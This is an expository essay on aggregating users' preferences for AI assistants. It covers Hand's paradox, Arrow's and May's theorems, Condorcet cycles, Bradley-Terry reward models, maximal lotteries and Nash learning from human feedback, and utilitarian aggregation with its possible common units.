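Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, draws on his 1992 paper to show how a comparison of two treatments can answer the wrong question. A researcher usually wants to know whether a future patient is more likely to do better under A or under B. The Wilcoxon test, a standard way to compare two groups, instead concerns whether a random patient on A does better than a different random patient on B. Hand showed that one of these probabilities can be above one half while the other is below it, a result now known as Hand's paradox.

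In an example from Even and Josse, two thirds of users would rate X at 2 and Y at 3, while the remaining third would rate X at 4 and Y at 1. Two thirds of users therefore prefer Y. But a pooled comparison, which compares one random user's rating of Y with another's rating of X, favours X. Y wins only if both raters come from the majority, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44 percent. With these ratings, the reversal happens whenever the minority is between about 29 and 50 percent of users. According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), strong assumptions are needed to guarantee that the within-user and pooled comparisons agree, such as a treatment effect that is the same for everyone.

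The pooled comparison also needs more information about welfare than pairwise counting does, because treating one user's 4 as better than another user's 3 assumes level comparability. It still can't replace the sum. If the minority rated X at 40 instead of 4, the sum would change greatly but the pooled comparison would stay the same.

Even and Josse propose comparing only people with the same recorded characteristics. If those characteristics separate the majority from the minority in the example, Y correctly wins two thirds of the comparisons. In a trial of a treatment for traumatic brain injury with over 12,000 patients, their method found a statistically significant effect where the usual pairings did not. This shows how much the choice of comparison matters, but not that the new estimate is the true share who benefit. The estimate is guaranteed to match the true share only if, among people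 with the same characteristics, knowing the outcome under one option doesn't help predict the outcome under the other. Even and Josse also consider this assumption strong.

### Getting both outcomes from the same user

The simplest solution is to have the same person compare both outputs side by side, so the developer doesn't need bounds or assumptions about association. If the interface lets users report a tie, the developer can also apply its chosen tie rule.

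However, the user judges the responses by how they look at the time. Ana can compare two recipes on her screen, but she will know more about them after cooking. A mistake in her tax advice might show up months later. She also cannot tell from one pair of responses whether an assistant will help her learn over time or make her dependent on it. Split tests can detect such effects because each user keeps one version and the developer can measure how they are doing later. This gives the developer better evidence about each outcome, but no single person compares both versions.

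A crossover test combines the two by giving each user one version for a period and then the other, with half the users starting on each. Hand notes that this lets researchers observe each person's difference directly, provided that the effect of the first treatment doesn't carry over into the second period. This condition will often fail with assistants. If X teaches Ana to fill in her tax return in the first month, she may get little from Y in the second, however good Y is. Randomizing the order stops this from favouring one version on average, but it doesn't correct the comparison for Ana herself. Her needs may also differ between the two months for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

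With yes-or-no outcomes, a developer could run a large split test and a small crossover test together. The split test would supply $p_1$ and $p_0$, and the crossover test would supply the one missing number, b, the share of users satisfied with both versions. If a representative sample of users tried both versions and 35 percent were satisfied with both, then 25 percent of users would be better off with Y and 15 percent worse off. With three outcome levels, the crossover test would have to show how often each score under X occurs with each score under Y.

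For some outcomes, the same person can't try both options. Hand's examples are survival time and methods of teaching children to read, and another is using an assistant to prepare for a one-off exam. The developer can measure how often users of each version pass, but knows only that the share who pass because of the new version lies between the bounds.

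## Why counting does not always give a ranking

Suppose the developer has solved these problems and knows each user's verdict on every pair of outputs. Counting the verdicts is enough to decide which of two outputs is better, but with three or more outputs, pairwise counting may not produce a ranking. Other rules that use only verdicts have different problems.

### Majority rule between two outputs

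The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for comparing two outputs, X and Y, that meets a short list of conditions. The rules he considered take each user's verdict (X, Y or indifferent) and return X, Y or a tie.

The rule must give a result for every possible set of verdicts. It must treat users equally, so that if Ana and Cara swap verdicts, the result stays the same. It must treat the outputs equally, so that if every user reverses her verdict, the result reverses too. It must also respond to support, so that if Y is tied or ahead and one user changes her mind in Y's favour, Y wins.

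The proof is short. Because the rule treats users equally, the result depends only on how many favour X and how many favour Y. If those numbers are equal, reversing every verdict leaves them the same, so the result can't change. But reversing every verdict must also reverse the result, so the result must be a tie. One extra supporter then breaks the tie in favour of the output she prefers, and further supporters of that output can't undo this.

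A developer may have good reasons to reject one of the conditions. A company that replaces X only when 60 percent of users prefer Y treats the outputs unequally, but switching may have drawbacks that the verdicts leave out. May's theorem isn't an argument against summing benefits when their sizes are known, because it covers only rules that use verdicts alone.

### A cycle that no score can reproduce

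Now let there be three outputs, which the users rank as follows. The utilities in brackets matter only later.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X (10) | Y (9) | Z (0) |
| Ben | Y (10) | Z (1) | X (0) |
| Cara | Z (5) | X (4) | Y (0) |

Ana and Cara prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cara prefer Z to X, so each output loses to another by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Each user's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we combine the three. Roberts (2006) uses the same rankings to introduce the subject in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*.

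A reward that gives each output one number cannot reproduce these results. That would require r(X) > r(Y), r(Y) > r(Z) and r(Z) > r(X), which would make r(X) greater than itself. In the Bradley-Terry model, each winner must lead by about 0.69 points to match a two-to-one split. The three leads would then add up to about 2.08, but the differences from X to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X must add up to zero. If users compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts even splits, as it would if users chose at random.

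If users don't compare every pair equally often, the developer's sampling determines which output comes first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when a Bradley-Terry model cannot match people's preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on which outputs people were shown. Suppose the developer draws each of the two outputs in a comparison at random, with a 40 percent chance of X, 40 percent of Y and 20 percent of Z. X then wins about 53 percent of its comparisons, Z 50 percent and Y 47 percent (counting an output against itself as half a win), and the fitted scores follow that order. Y comes first if X is the rare output instead, and Z comes first if Y is.

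How often cycles occur depends on how preferences vary. If each of three users were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three outputs, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or one in eighteen. The chance rises with the number of outputs, and an assistant can produce a huge number of them. But preferences are not random. If outputs differ only in length, for example, and each user likes a response less the further it is from her ideal length, majority cycles are impossible, as the economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s.

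### Arrow's theorem

A developer might hope that some other rule would turn users' rankings into a collective ranking without this problem. Arrow's impossibility theorem sets a limit on that hope. It applies whenever there are at least two users and three outputs, and it asks four things of a rule:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent ranking, with no cycles, whatever the users' rankings are.
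- If every user prefers one output to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two outputs depends only on how users rank those two. This condition is called independence.
- No single user is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four.

We can sketch the proof with the cycle above. A group is decisive if the collective ranking follows the group whenever its members agree about a pair, whatever everyone else prefers. By the second condition, the group of all users is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more users contains a smaller decisive group.

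Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive. Both prefer Y to Z, so the collective ranking puts Y above Z. If it also puts X above Z, then Ana has prevailed on that pair over Ben and Cara, who both prefer Z to X. If it doesn't, X is no higher than Z and therefore below Y, so Ben has prevailed over Ana and Cara, who both prefer X to Y.

One such victory makes that person decisive on every pair. Suppose the rule put X above Z because Ana did, although Ben and Cara both preferred Z. By independence, it does so whenever the three split this way, whatever anyone thinks of Y. Now let Ana rank X first, Z second and Y third, while Ben and Cara both put Z first. The rule puts X above Z because of Ana, and Z above Y because everyone agrees, so it must put X above Y. Ben and Cara could rank X and Y either way, so Ana decides that pair too. Similar steps extend her power to every pair. In a larger population, the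 same splitting shrinks the decisive group to one person, the dictator that the fourth condition forbids.

The step from one victory to general power depends on having only ordinal information. If the utilities in the table share a common unit, Ana gains 10 from having X rather than Z, while Ben and Cara lose 1 each. A rule that used these amounts might rank X above Z here, but Z above X if Ana's gain were small. If the rule uses only each person's ordering, it must rank X and Z the same way in both cases.

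Every rule based on rankings therefore lacks some desirable property. Pairwise counting does not guarantee a consistent ranking. A fitted reward model always ranks the outputs, but it violates independence, because adding a third output can change which of the first two scores higher. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, consider richer information about welfare the most promising way to avoid this problem. Of the rules they survey for ranking lists of utilities, only dictatorships always give the same ranking after each user's utilities are transformed by a separate increasing function.

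### Why each user's own scale is not enough

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's four conditions still conflict when a rule can use each user's cardinal utilities but cannot compare them between users. These utilities measure how strongly a user prefers one output to another, and she could reveal them through choices between gambles.

The reason is that an affine rewriting can turn any two values into any other two in the same order, as it turned Cara's 9 and 4 into 100 and 1 earlier. In general, to turn p and q into p′ and q′, set

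$$b = \frac{p' - q'}{p - q}, \qquad a = p' - b\,p$$

Sen's result follows in three steps. Suppose each user orders X and Y the same way in two collections of utilities, u and v.

1. For each user, choose the a and b that turn her two values in v into her two values in u, and apply them to all her utilities in v. Call the result w.
2. Since w is only a rewriting of v, the rule must rank outputs the same way for both.
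3. Since w and u give every user identical utilities for X and Y, independence requires the rule to rank X and Y the same way for both.

The rule therefore ranks X and Y the same way for u and v, however much the sizes of the benefits differ. It depends only on how each person orders the options, so Arrow's theorem applies.

Ana's gambles do show that, for her, Y is much closer in value to X than to Z. But as Roberts points out, such information always involves at least three outputs, and independence excludes information about the third when a rule ranks the other two.

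The first step fails if everyone must have the same b. Ana's gain of 10 from X over Z and Ben's loss of 1 then grow or shrink together, so no rewriting can turn them into a gain of 1 and a loss of 10. The ratio between them is therefore information that a sum can use. With the table's utilities in a common unit, the totals rank Y first with 19, X second with 14 and Z third with 6. Summing satisfies all four of Arrow's conditions, although the ranking still depends on the unit.

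Escaping Arrow's theorem requires some comparison between people, but not necessarily cardinal information. The minimum rule meets the four conditions using only an ordering of welfare levels across users. A designer who wants to weigh gains against losses needs a common unit across users.

A designer who refuses to compare people can give up independence instead. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, do this for a different problem, deciding whose solar panels to throttle when a local power grid is overloaded. They don't assume that a kilowatt is worth the same to every household. Their rule measures what fraction of the way each household gets from a fallback outcome to the best it could expect, and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. The ranking then depends on which fallback and best outcomes the grid operator picks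 as reference points.

### A fixed baseline prevents cycles

Baseline counting gives up independence in a similar way, but needs only verdicts. Its scores are numbers, which can't form a cycle, but the choice of reference can decide which output wins. Suppose the developer is comparing outputs a and b, and could use either s or t as the baseline:

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ana | a, s, b, t |
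| Ben | t, a, s, b |
| Cara | b, t, a, s |

With baseline s, output a scores 3 and output b scores 1. With baseline t, a scores 1 and b scores 2. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, but a wins with baseline s and b wins with baseline t.

This happens because a user affects the difference between two scores only if the baseline lies between the two outputs in her ranking. Ana and Ben prefer a to b, but Ana is better off with either output than with t, and Ben with neither, so only Cara's preference for b affects the result. Even a unanimous preference may not affect the scores. All three users prefer a to s, but both score 1 against t.

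The natural baseline is the assistant users have now, but a developer who updates the baseline after every release is back to pairwise counting. Suppose the developer starts with a and replaces it with t, which Ben and Cara prefer. It then replaces t with b, which Ana and Cara prefer, and b with s, which Ana and Ben prefer. Each release makes two of the three users better off, yet all three end up worse off with s than they were with a.

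### Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

When pairwise counts form a cycle, the developer can still use them to get an answer by choosing a probability distribution over outputs. This suits language models because they already sample responses from a distribution. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats on average. One distribution beats another on average if, over many random draws of one output from each, more users on average prefer the first output than prefer the second.

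We can find such a distribution by treating the choice as a game between two players. Each player picks an output without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the share of users who prefer her output minus the share who prefer her opponent's. For the cycle of X, Y and Z, the payoffs are:

| First player's choice | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
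| Y | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Z | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

This game is rock, paper, scissors, where any predictable choice loses, so the first player picks X, Y and Z at random with probabilities x, y and z. She needs an average payoff of at least zero against each single output. She then also averages at least zero against an opponent who randomizes, because that payoff is an average of her payoffs against the single outputs.

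- Against X, her average is (z − y)/3, so z must be at least y.
- Against Y, it is (x − z)/3, so x must be at least z.
- Against Z, it is (y − x)/3, so y must be at least x.

Together these give z ≥ y ≥ x ≥ z, so all three probabilities are one third.

A maximal lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When one output beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), this is the only case where the lottery picks a single output with certainty.

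The size of each majority matters as well as its direction. Suppose 40 percent of users share Ana's ranking, 35 percent Ben's and 25 percent Cara's. Then X beats Y by 30 points, Y beats Z by 50, and Z beats X by 20. In a cycle of three, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery gives X 50 percent, Y 20 percent and Z 30 percent. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank Y first, because Y's large win over Z outweighs its loss to X and gives it the highest average win rate, 55 percent.

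In the example with two baselines, the lottery picks a, b and t a third of the time each. It never picks s, which everyone likes less than a.

The lottery uses no information about the size of benefits, so users may not like it. If each user values a lottery at its average utility, equal chances of X, Y and Z are worth about 6.3 to Ana and 3.7 to Ben. Both would prefer getting Y every time, which is worth 9 to Ana and 10 to Ben. The lottery still ties with Y under the official comparison, which counts verdicts on single drawn outputs. To count how many users prefer one distribution to another, the developer would need each user's cardinal utilities, but they would not have to be in a common unit.

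Halpern and colleagues raise the further concern that adding a near-copy of an output can change the other outputs' chances, however close the resemblance, even though adding an exact copy does not. This matters for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues also report a worst-case guarantee on average utility for maximal lotteries.

### Training a model towards the lottery

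A developer can't write out the payoff table for every possible response, so it has to approximate the game through training. Munos and colleagues call their method Nash learning from human feedback, after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Each training step works as follows:

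1. Draw a prompt.
2. Generate one response from the assistant being trained and another from an opponent.
3. Use the preference model to estimate the chance that people prefer the assistant's response.
4. Make that response more likely if the chance is above one half, and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The opponent is usually a model derived from the assistant, such as a blend of its current and starting versions. The opponent improves as the assistant does, so the assistant cannot win by exploiting one fixed opponent.

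*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the drift penalty, the solution of this game is the maximal lottery, provided that ties count as half a win. If indifferent people pick at random, their recorded choices already count ties this way on average.

With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as the target of the Nash learning algorithms it discusses. At that equilibrium,

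$$\text{new probability of } Y \;\propto\; \text{old probability of } Y \times e^{w(Y)/\tau}$$

where w(Y) is the chance that a random user prefers Y to a response drawn from the trained assistant, and τ is the strength of the penalty. This resembles the formula for ordinary RLHF, but w(Y) takes the place of a fixed score. It falls when the assistant starts giving more of the responses that beat Y, and that lets the method represent a cycle. The penalty also pulls the result away from the exact lottery, so if the starting model rarely produces Z, the trained one will tend to produce it too rarely as well.

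Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by training it to name a favourite colour from red, green and blue. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each of several invented populations. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF always produced green, even though nothing in the preferences favoured it. Random variation in training can give one colour a slightly higher reward, and further training then increases the difference.

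In another of their populations, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. A majority prefers blue to each of the others, but RLHF chose red almost every time. It switched to blue when the experimenters removed green from the options. The lottery method chose blue with or without green. The experiment confirms that the methods behave as the theory predicts, but it used only one prompt and three possible answers, so it doesn't show how they compare on realistic tasks.

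Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge their summaries in pairs. The best Nash-trained model beat all thirteen others, including the RLHF model, which it beat in about 60 percent of comparisons. They caution that this comparison isn't fair because the two methods used different learned models of preference. The experiment also didn't involve disagreement between people, since there was only one judge, or a cycle among the top models, since one model beat all the rest.

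One of their models trained only against the fixed starting model, which is similar to baseline counting. It beat that opponent 94 percent of the time but lost to every other trained model. The other trained models beat the starting model even more often, 96 to 99 percent of the time, so the losses may come from training less well rather than from optimizing against one baseline.

Nash learning takes more computation than training against a reward model because each step requires a second response from the opponent. If the opponent is a blend of the current and starting models, the developer has to run both models for every word or word fragment and mix their predictions. Some older methods for solving such games would also require storing many past versions of the assistant, which Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm to avoid. They prove that it converges to the equilibrium when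 every response has its own adjustable probability, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. Even in that case, their bound on the remaining error after a given number of steps is proportional to 1/τ², so halving the penalty τ to get closer to the true lottery quadruples the bound.

Comparing every pair of responses is also more work than scoring each one, but the developer may be able to keep the preference model for longer. A reward model's scores depend on the mix of responses in its training data, so Munos and colleagues expect that developers will have to retrain it as the assistant changes. The share of people who prefer one given response to another doesn't depend on that mix, although a preference model trained on limited data will be less accurate for kinds of responses that are rare in that data.

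## What justifies a sum, and where its common unit could come from

The sum meets Arrow's conditions if users' utilities share a unit. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved a converse in 1977. If a designer can compare the sizes of users' gains but not their levels of welfare, treats users equally, and accepts conditions like Arrow's, then the designer must rank outputs by the sum.

### Why the conditions lead to a sum

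The theorem is about rules that return a ranking for every possible collection of utilities, with at least three outputs. It sets four conditions:

- The ranking of two outputs depends only on users' utilities for those two. This is weaker than Arrow's independence, because the rule may use the utilities themselves and not just each user's order.
- If every user is at least as well off with X as with Y, then X ranks at least as high. If some user is also strictly better off with X, then X ranks strictly higher.
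- If two users exchange all their utilities, the ranking stays the same.
- Replacing each $u_i$ with $a_i + b u_i$, where b is the same for everyone, leaves the ranking unchanged.

The first two conditions together imply that the ranking of two outputs depends only on the utilities they give users, so we can compare lists of utilities directly. Suppose output X gives two users, Ana and Ben, utilities of 7 and 1, while output Y gives them 3 and 5. Both totals are 8, and we can show that the outputs must tie.

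1. The list (7, 1) ties with (1, 7). If it ranked higher, exchanging the two users would make (1, 7) rank above (7, 1), which is a contradiction.
2. We can therefore compare (1, 7) with (3, 5). Subtract 1 from Ana's utility in both lists and 5 from Ben's. The fourth condition allows this, and leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0).
3. These are the same two numbers in a different order, so they tie, and so do the original lists.

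The same steps work for any two lists with equal totals. If the totals differ, as with (8, 1) and (3, 5), (8, 1) beats (7, 1) by the second condition, and (7, 1) ties with (3, 5), so (8, 1) beats (3, 5). With more users, we repeat the sorting and subtracting until only zeros remain. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted this argument from the mathematician John Milnor's work on choice under uncertainty.

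The proof relies on subtracting different amounts from different users and never multiplies by b. Such subtraction is harmless only if the designer can't say who is better off. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, prove a stronger version that permits only such additions and subtractions. So the sum follows even when the numerical size of a gain is meaningful, as long as users' levels can't be compared. Someone who thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to a badly off person will object to the second step, because it erases the fact that one user had 1 and the other 7.

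If levels are comparable too, other rules become available, including the minimum rule, and singling out the sum takes extra conditions. Blackorby and colleagues present a 1978 result by Eric Maskin that uses two. Small changes in utility must not cause jumps in the ranking, and users who are equally well off under both outputs must not affect the comparison. Both conditions still allow a rule that adds the square roots of utilities, which favours people who have less. That rule is excluded if the ranking must also stay the same when the same number is added to everyone's utility. It ranks (3, 3) above (0, 9), but after we add 16 to each utility, it ranks (16, 25) above (19, 19). A designer who thinks utility has a meaningful zero can reject that last requirement.

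Blackorby and colleagues also derive the sum without any condition about information. They assume that a gain of a given size is equally good whoever receives it, and that making everyone better off is an improvement. Moving a point from Ben to Ana then makes no difference, so every list is as good as an equal division of its total. This makes clear what a designer accepts by using the sum, but anyone who doubts the sum will probably doubt the first assumption.

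All these results assume a common unit, and they apply equally to Cara's original utilities and to those utilities divided by ten. Arrow complained that he didn't know where the utilities were supposed to come from: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

The economist John Harsanyi tried to justify the sum in 1955 using choices between gambles. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with three conditions. First, each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, meaning that she ranks them by the average of some utility function. Second, the overall ranking also follows expected utility theory. Third, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better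 for someone, it is strictly better overall.

The conclusion is that the overall ranking maximizes a weighted sum of users' utilities. To see why, let W be the overall utility function. Two gambles that are equally good for each user must be equally good overall, so W depends only on the users' utilities. A coin flip between two outputs gives each user the average of her two utilities, and it must also give W the average of its two values. A function that always turns averages into averages is linear:

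$$W = c + \sum_i w_i u_i$$

The third condition makes every weight $w_i$ positive.

Harsanyi's conditions exclude many rules for choosing between outputs, including maximizing the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. Suppose one output gives two users 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a third gives each of them 0.4. A designer who follows the worst-off rule prefers the third output to a coin flip between the first two, because the flip always leaves one user with 0. But both users prefer the flip, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, and Harsanyi's third condition requires the designer to agree with them. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the condition. Here it requires the designer to prefer a flip that always leaves the users unequal.

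But the theorem doesn't specify the weights. A designer who gives Ana, Ben and Cara weights of 1, 1 and 1 would reject Y, while one who gives them 1, 1 and 0.1 would accept it, and both sets of weights satisfy every condition. A designer who already had an overall ranking could work out the weights from it, but one who is trying to find the ranking still has to decide how much Cara's points count relative to Ana's.

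Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark developed. The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, and they may not measure amounts of welfare. Suppose welfare comes in definite amounts, and two cautious users each rank gambles by the expected square root of their own welfare. X leaves them with welfare of 0 and 100, and Y leaves them with 36 each. X gives the higher total welfare, 100 to 72, but Y gives the higher sum of gamble utilities, 12 to 10. On this view, Harsanyi showed that the overall ranking follows some weighted sum of utilities, but not that it follows a sum of welfare.

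Greaves replies that there was no precise quantity for Harsanyi to miss. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not settle how to compare the sizes of two improvements, even within a single life. Choices between gambles are one way to make the word precise, so the dispute is largely about meaning. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) also defend Harsanyi, by asking when a ranking of riskless outcomes extends to gambles in a way that satisfies the theorem's conditions. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think their proposal provides the normative support it needs.

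The debate is about how to measure one person's gains, and Greaves sets comparisons between people aside as a separate issue. Even if gambles measure Cara's welfare perfectly, they leave the factor k undetermined.

### Robbins's challenge

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparing the welfare of different people is purely normative and has no scientific content. If Cara says that her loss exceeds Ana's gain and Ana denies it, the choices each makes for herself don't seem to settle who is right.

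According to Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Robbins accepted that normative analysis has an important place in economics. He did not conclude that economists should avoid interpersonal comparisons. If Robbins is right, a developer may still use a sum, but should present the conversion rate as a value judgement instead of a measurement.

Others think the claim goes too far. Pivato compares a person who is comfortable, healthy and safe with one who is dying of haemorrhagic fever. It seems fairly uncontroversial that the first is better off on any account of welfare. He also points out that we make similar comparisons within our own lives. Someone who saves for retirement judges that the money will do more for her later self than for her present one, and someone who considers psychotherapy compares her present self with a person who would have different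 desires. Pivato counts these as comparisons between people because the minds involved differ. A sceptic can answer that memory connects a person to her past self, but nothing similar connects Ana to Cara.

These replies support rough comparisons, mostly of levels and in extreme cases. A sum needs a rate of exchange between different people's gains, and economists and philosophers have proposed several units to provide one.

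### An observer who might be anyone

In Harsanyi's other argument, the Impartial Observer Theorem, an observer must choose between outputs knowing that she is equally likely to turn out to be any of the users. We could measure the unit by asking her to choose between gambles over positions. For example, we could ask whether she would rather be Ana with Y or take a coin flip between being Cara with X and being Cara with Y. Since one person makes all the choices, her answers put everyone's utilities on one scale.

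If the observer agrees with the original numbers, she expects 5 from X and 4 from Y, and picks X. But another observer might think Cara's points are worth a tenth of Ana's. He expects 2.3 from X and 2.8 from Y, and picks Y. Cara's own choices fit both views. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar thought experiment, but in his version the person behind the veil of ignorance protects the worst-off position. In the original table, that person would pick Y.

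The method also requires the observer to imagine being Cara with Cara's tastes, which is harder the less the two have in common. Pivato explores a weaker assumption, that people can accurately judge how someone is doing only if that person's mind is similar to their own. Each person's judgments then cover a small group of similar people, and where these groups overlap, we can link them into a chain from Ana to Cara. The links have to be consistent with each other, and small errors may add up along a long chain.

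### The smallest difference a person notices

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested counting the smallest differences people can perceive. Psychologists call these just noticeable differences, and usually define one as the smallest increase a person detects at least 75 percent of the time. One extra grain of sugar in coffee is too little for anyone to taste, but most people can taste an extra spoonful.

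*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) uses each person's smallest noticeable difference in utility as the common unit. In its model, a person strictly prefers Y to X only when her utility for Y is higher by more than a threshold $\delta_i$. Dividing all of Cara's utilities by ten also divides her threshold by ten, so the number of noticeable steps between two outputs doesn't depend on her scale. If Ana and Ben have thresholds of 0.5, each gains two steps from Y. If Cara's threshold is 2, she loses two and a half steps, and Y wins by 4 to 2.5. If her threshold is also 0.5, she loses ten steps, and X wins by 10 to 4.

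Counting steps measures benefits, but the claim that every step should matter equally comes from a separate axiom called Consistency. When only one person's bundle of goods changes, society must prefer the change exactly when she does, and must be indifferent when she can't tell the difference. The smallest change in Ana's bundle that she can notice is then also the smallest that affects society's preference, and the same is true for Cara. One step therefore counts the same for either of them, and the rule becomes a weighted sum in which each person's weight is $1/\delta_i$.

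One could apply this to an assistant by repeatedly showing users pairs of responses that differ in quality by varying amounts. But a careful reader who notices small differences would then count for more than a hurried one, even if better responses would help them equally. Reward models trained on people's choices have a similar problem, because they use the randomness in choices as their unit. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* instead uses just perceivable increments of happiness as the unit. These are closer to what a designer wants to add up, but harder to observe than choices.

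The 75 percent threshold is also a convention. The choice of threshold doesn't affect users' relative weights if, as a difference grows, everyone's chance of noticing it rises in the same pattern. If the patterns differ, using 90 percent instead can change those weights.

Ignoring changes too small to notice can make society's preferences circular. If a million people each give Ana one cent, none of them notices the loss, but Ana becomes 10,000 dollars richer. A society that ignored those losses could prefer passing the cents to Ana, then to Ben, and eventually back to Ana. Argenziano and Gilboa avoid this by applying their axiom only when nobody else's bundle changes at all, so the sum still includes every loss, however small.

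### Money

Money is easier to measure. Suppose Ana and Ben would each pay 2 dollars to have Y instead of X, and Cara would pay 1 dollar to keep X. Y then comes out ahead by 3 dollars, and the calculation needs no judgement about anyone's mind. But Cara may have offered so little because she has little money. Adding dollars assumes that a dollar benefits everyone equally, which most people doubt when incomes differ.

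Noticeable differences are one way to quantify that doubt. Under Weber's Law, which Argenziano and Gilboa use in another paper, people notice proportional changes, so noticeable steps are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the smallest change people notice is 1 percent, an extra 100 dollars is nearly ten steps for someone with 1,000 dollars and a tenth of a step for someone with 100,000. Correcting the dollar total this way means accepting the noticeable step as the real unit, along with its problems.

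### Any objective change can be a yardstick

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, published in August 2026, ask what all such units have in common. They define a unit as a way of changing outcomes that anyone can describe without knowing people's preferences, such as "everyone has t more dollars". Write $\varphi_t(x)$ for outcome x after adding t units. Users' utilities are comparable if the same change adds the same amount to each of them:

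$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t \quad \text{for every user } i$$

This must hold for every outcome x and every feasible amount t. The change can involve several goods at once. For example, multiplying everything a household consumes by $e^t$ qualifies if it adds t to everyone's utility.

Waiting time could play this role for an assistant. Suppose that a minute less of waiting always means the same to a given user, however long she already waits and whichever output she gets, and suppose the same is true of dollars. We can then express each user's gain from Y in either unit:

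| | Gain from Y in dollars | Gain from Y in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | +1 |
| Ben | +2 | +1 |
| Cara | −1 | −5 |
| **Total** | +3 | −3 |

Ana would pay $2 or wait one more minute to get Y, and Cara would pay $1 or wait five more minutes to keep X. Everyone's preferences are the same in both columns. Measuring in minutes gives Cara's original scale, and measuring in dollars gives the scale with her numbers divided by ten, so choosing a unit has replaced choosing k.

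Caradonna and Raines prove that a change can serve as a unit for a user if it passes two tests. More of it must always be better for her, and adding the same amount to two outcomes must never reverse her preference between them. Choosing a unit then fixes her utility function except for an added constant. D'Aspremont and Gevers's fourth condition preserves this information, and Caradonna and Raines show that the 1977 result still holds when applied only to comparable utilities. The sum follows from the same conditions, but there is now a reason to treat differences in utility as comparable.

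A common unit doesn't always exist. If the only possible outcomes are gambles between X and Y, then Ana and Ben want a higher chance of Y while Cara wants a lower one, so no change benefits all three. Adding a third outcome can provide a unit. Suppose having no assistant, R, is worth 0 to everyone, and the other utilities are as in the original table. Moving probability from R to X then benefits everyone, so we can count a complete move from R to X as one unit for each user. In that unit, Ana's gain from replacing X with Y is 1/4, Ben's is 1/2 and Cara's is −5/9, so the sum favors Y by about 0.19. If the unit is instead a complete move from R to Y, the gains are 1/5, 1/3 and −5/4, and the sum favors X by about 0.72.

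Both calculations use only each user's choices between gambles, so multiplying Cara's utilities by k changes neither result. Caradonna and Raines trace the undetermined weights in Harsanyi's theorem to the choice of unit. Any shift in probability that everyone likes can serve as the unit, and each gives its own set of weights. With money prizes, using a shift from the smallest prize to the largest gives everyone the same range of utility, a rule known as relative utilitarianism. Using a shift that multiplies the probability of every prize except the smallest by a common factor gives the product rule, because adding logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying. If people's preferences over gambles are varied enough, these kinds of unit and their combinations are the only ones available.

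The theory can also rule out a unit that looks natural. Economists sometimes measure a household's welfare as the amount of money that would make it equally well off at fixed reference prices. Caradonna and Raines consider three households that spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of their incomes on one good and the rest on another. The third has twice the income of each of the others. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good.

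If the unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, the households' losses add up to about 0.65 from taxing the first good and 0.88 from taxing the second, so the government should tax the first. If the unit is money, the losses add up to about 1.55 and 1.31, so the government should tax the second. The money measure gives more weight to the richest household, which mainly buys the first good.

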